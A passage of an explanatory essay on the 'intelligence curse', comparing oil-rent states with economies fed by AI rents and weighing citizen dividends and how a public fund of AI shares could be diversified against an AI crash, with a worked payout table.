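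Not all oil states fit the theory. *Position* wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among rentier states whose citizens mostly live in abject poverty. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which also had a single ruler for decades and had similar oil income per person. Oman cut deaths among young children from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010, while most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed very poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers used public services to win support because they faced a serious rebellion. A reader commenting on Drago and Laine's essays objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for good institutions alone to explain why Norway escaped the resource curse.

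AI companies, unlike oil fields, can also move. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that they offer to develop their product in any country. A government that taxes them heavily could therefore end up with less money than an oil state and still depend on them.

Citizens of a democracy can vote even if they pay no tax. Retired people pay little tax on wages, yet governments spend more on them than on almost any other group. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that democracies can keep committing to redistribution after AI transforms the economy. They note that Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis, but that elected governments built the welfare state instead.

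The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) reads the same history differently in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. Carvalho thinks governments built the welfare state to prevent socialist revolution, when the rich still needed workers. On this view, once the rich no longer need workers, they would have no reason to support schools or a basic income. The disagreement is about whether voting is enough without the power to strike or rebel. No country offers a clean test, because none has kept free elections after most of its people stopped being economically useful.

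The United States is a long way from that point. Taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than 80% of federal revenue, and the corporate tax brings in less than a tenth. But Korinek and Lockwood warn that revenue from taxes on labor could shrink just when people most need help.

### Would dividends help?

A dividend gives every citizen a reason to notice when politicians raid the fund. Jay Hammond, the governor who created Alaska's dividend, wanted it to have this effect. People seem to watch their own money more closely, as the Colombian evidence on oil royalties suggested. In Laura Paler's experiment in Indonesia, people prompted to think about taxes monitored their district's budget more than people prompted to think about a windfall, although information about how officials spent the windfall narrowed the gap. A government could use both effects by paying out rents as dividends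 and taxing some of the money back.

Alaska's experience is only partly encouraging. The dividend has helped to protect the fund's principal for more than forty years, but legislators now pay less than a third of the formula amount. The dividend may also have made Alaskans less willing to pay state taxes, which leaves the state more dependent on the fund.

Dividends do little about the underlying problem if citizens have no other influence. Iran began paying nearly all of its people a fixed monthly sum in 2010, and inflation wiped out most of its value within a decade. Under the intelligence curse, a government could also let a dividend shrink. A dividend would work better alongside schools, paid work and taxes that make government revenue depend on how well people are doing.

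### What a fund fed by AI rents would have to do differently

Oil prices can fall sharply, but many countries and industries buy oil, whereas AI rents may come from a handful of companies whose values depend on the same expectations. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimates what would happen if AI failed to deliver the productivity gains that investors expect. Shares would fall 53%, bonds would gain 10%, and Norway's fund would lose 35%, or NOK 7.4 trillion, equal to almost 13 years of its current payments to the budget. A version of the test a year earlier gave a loss of 18%, according to Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026).

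Norway's fund owns shares in thousands of companies, yet technology companies still make up 32% of its shares by value. A fund holding only AI shares would do worse in an AI crash. Suppose a state collects $3 million a year in data center taxes and spends 3% of a $100 million fund of AI shares, for a total of $6 million a year. If a crash halved the taxes and cut the fund's value by 70%, the state would have $2.4 million a year.

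| What the fund holds | Fund after the crash | State's yearly money, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI shares only | 30 | 6.0 → 2.4 |
| A mix like Norway's | 65 | 6.0 → 3.5 |
| Bonds only | 110 | 6.0 → 4.8 |

Bonds protect the state best, but they usually earn less and would probably not support a 3% payout over the long run. A state or county that already relies on AI taxes should still hold fewer AI shares than an ordinary investor. In 2017 the managers of Norway's oil fund advised selling its oil and gas shares because the state's income already depended on oil. In 2019 the government agreed to sell only the shares in companies that specialise in finding and producing oil.

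Excluding AI shares would be harder than excluding oil shares. Norges Bank advises against limits on single companies or sectors, partly because expectations about AI also affect the share prices of firms well outside the technology sector. A limit on one company would also stop working if the company split in two. A fund that left out the largest chip, cloud and model companies would reduce its exposure to AI but not remove it.

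The federal government depends mostly on taxes on wages, so it has more reason to keep AI shares as insurance against job losses. If AI does worse than expected, the shares fall but people still have their jobs and keep paying tax, unless the crash causes a recession.

Whoever holds the fund has to decide how fast to pass losses on to recipients. If a fund falls from 100 to 65 and stays there, its five-year average falls to 93, then 86, 79, 72 and finally 65. Basing payouts on that average gives families time to adjust, but in the first year a payout of 5% of the average takes about 7% of the fund's current value. Norway's managers keep shares near 70% of their fund by buying more after a crash, which is possible only if the fund has other assets to sell.

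A fund that starts with donated AI shares would at first hold nothing else. It would need to sell some every year, even when rising prices make selling look like a mistake, and keep its first dividends small. If it sold a tenth of its remaining shares each year, it would still hold 35% of the original shares after a decade.
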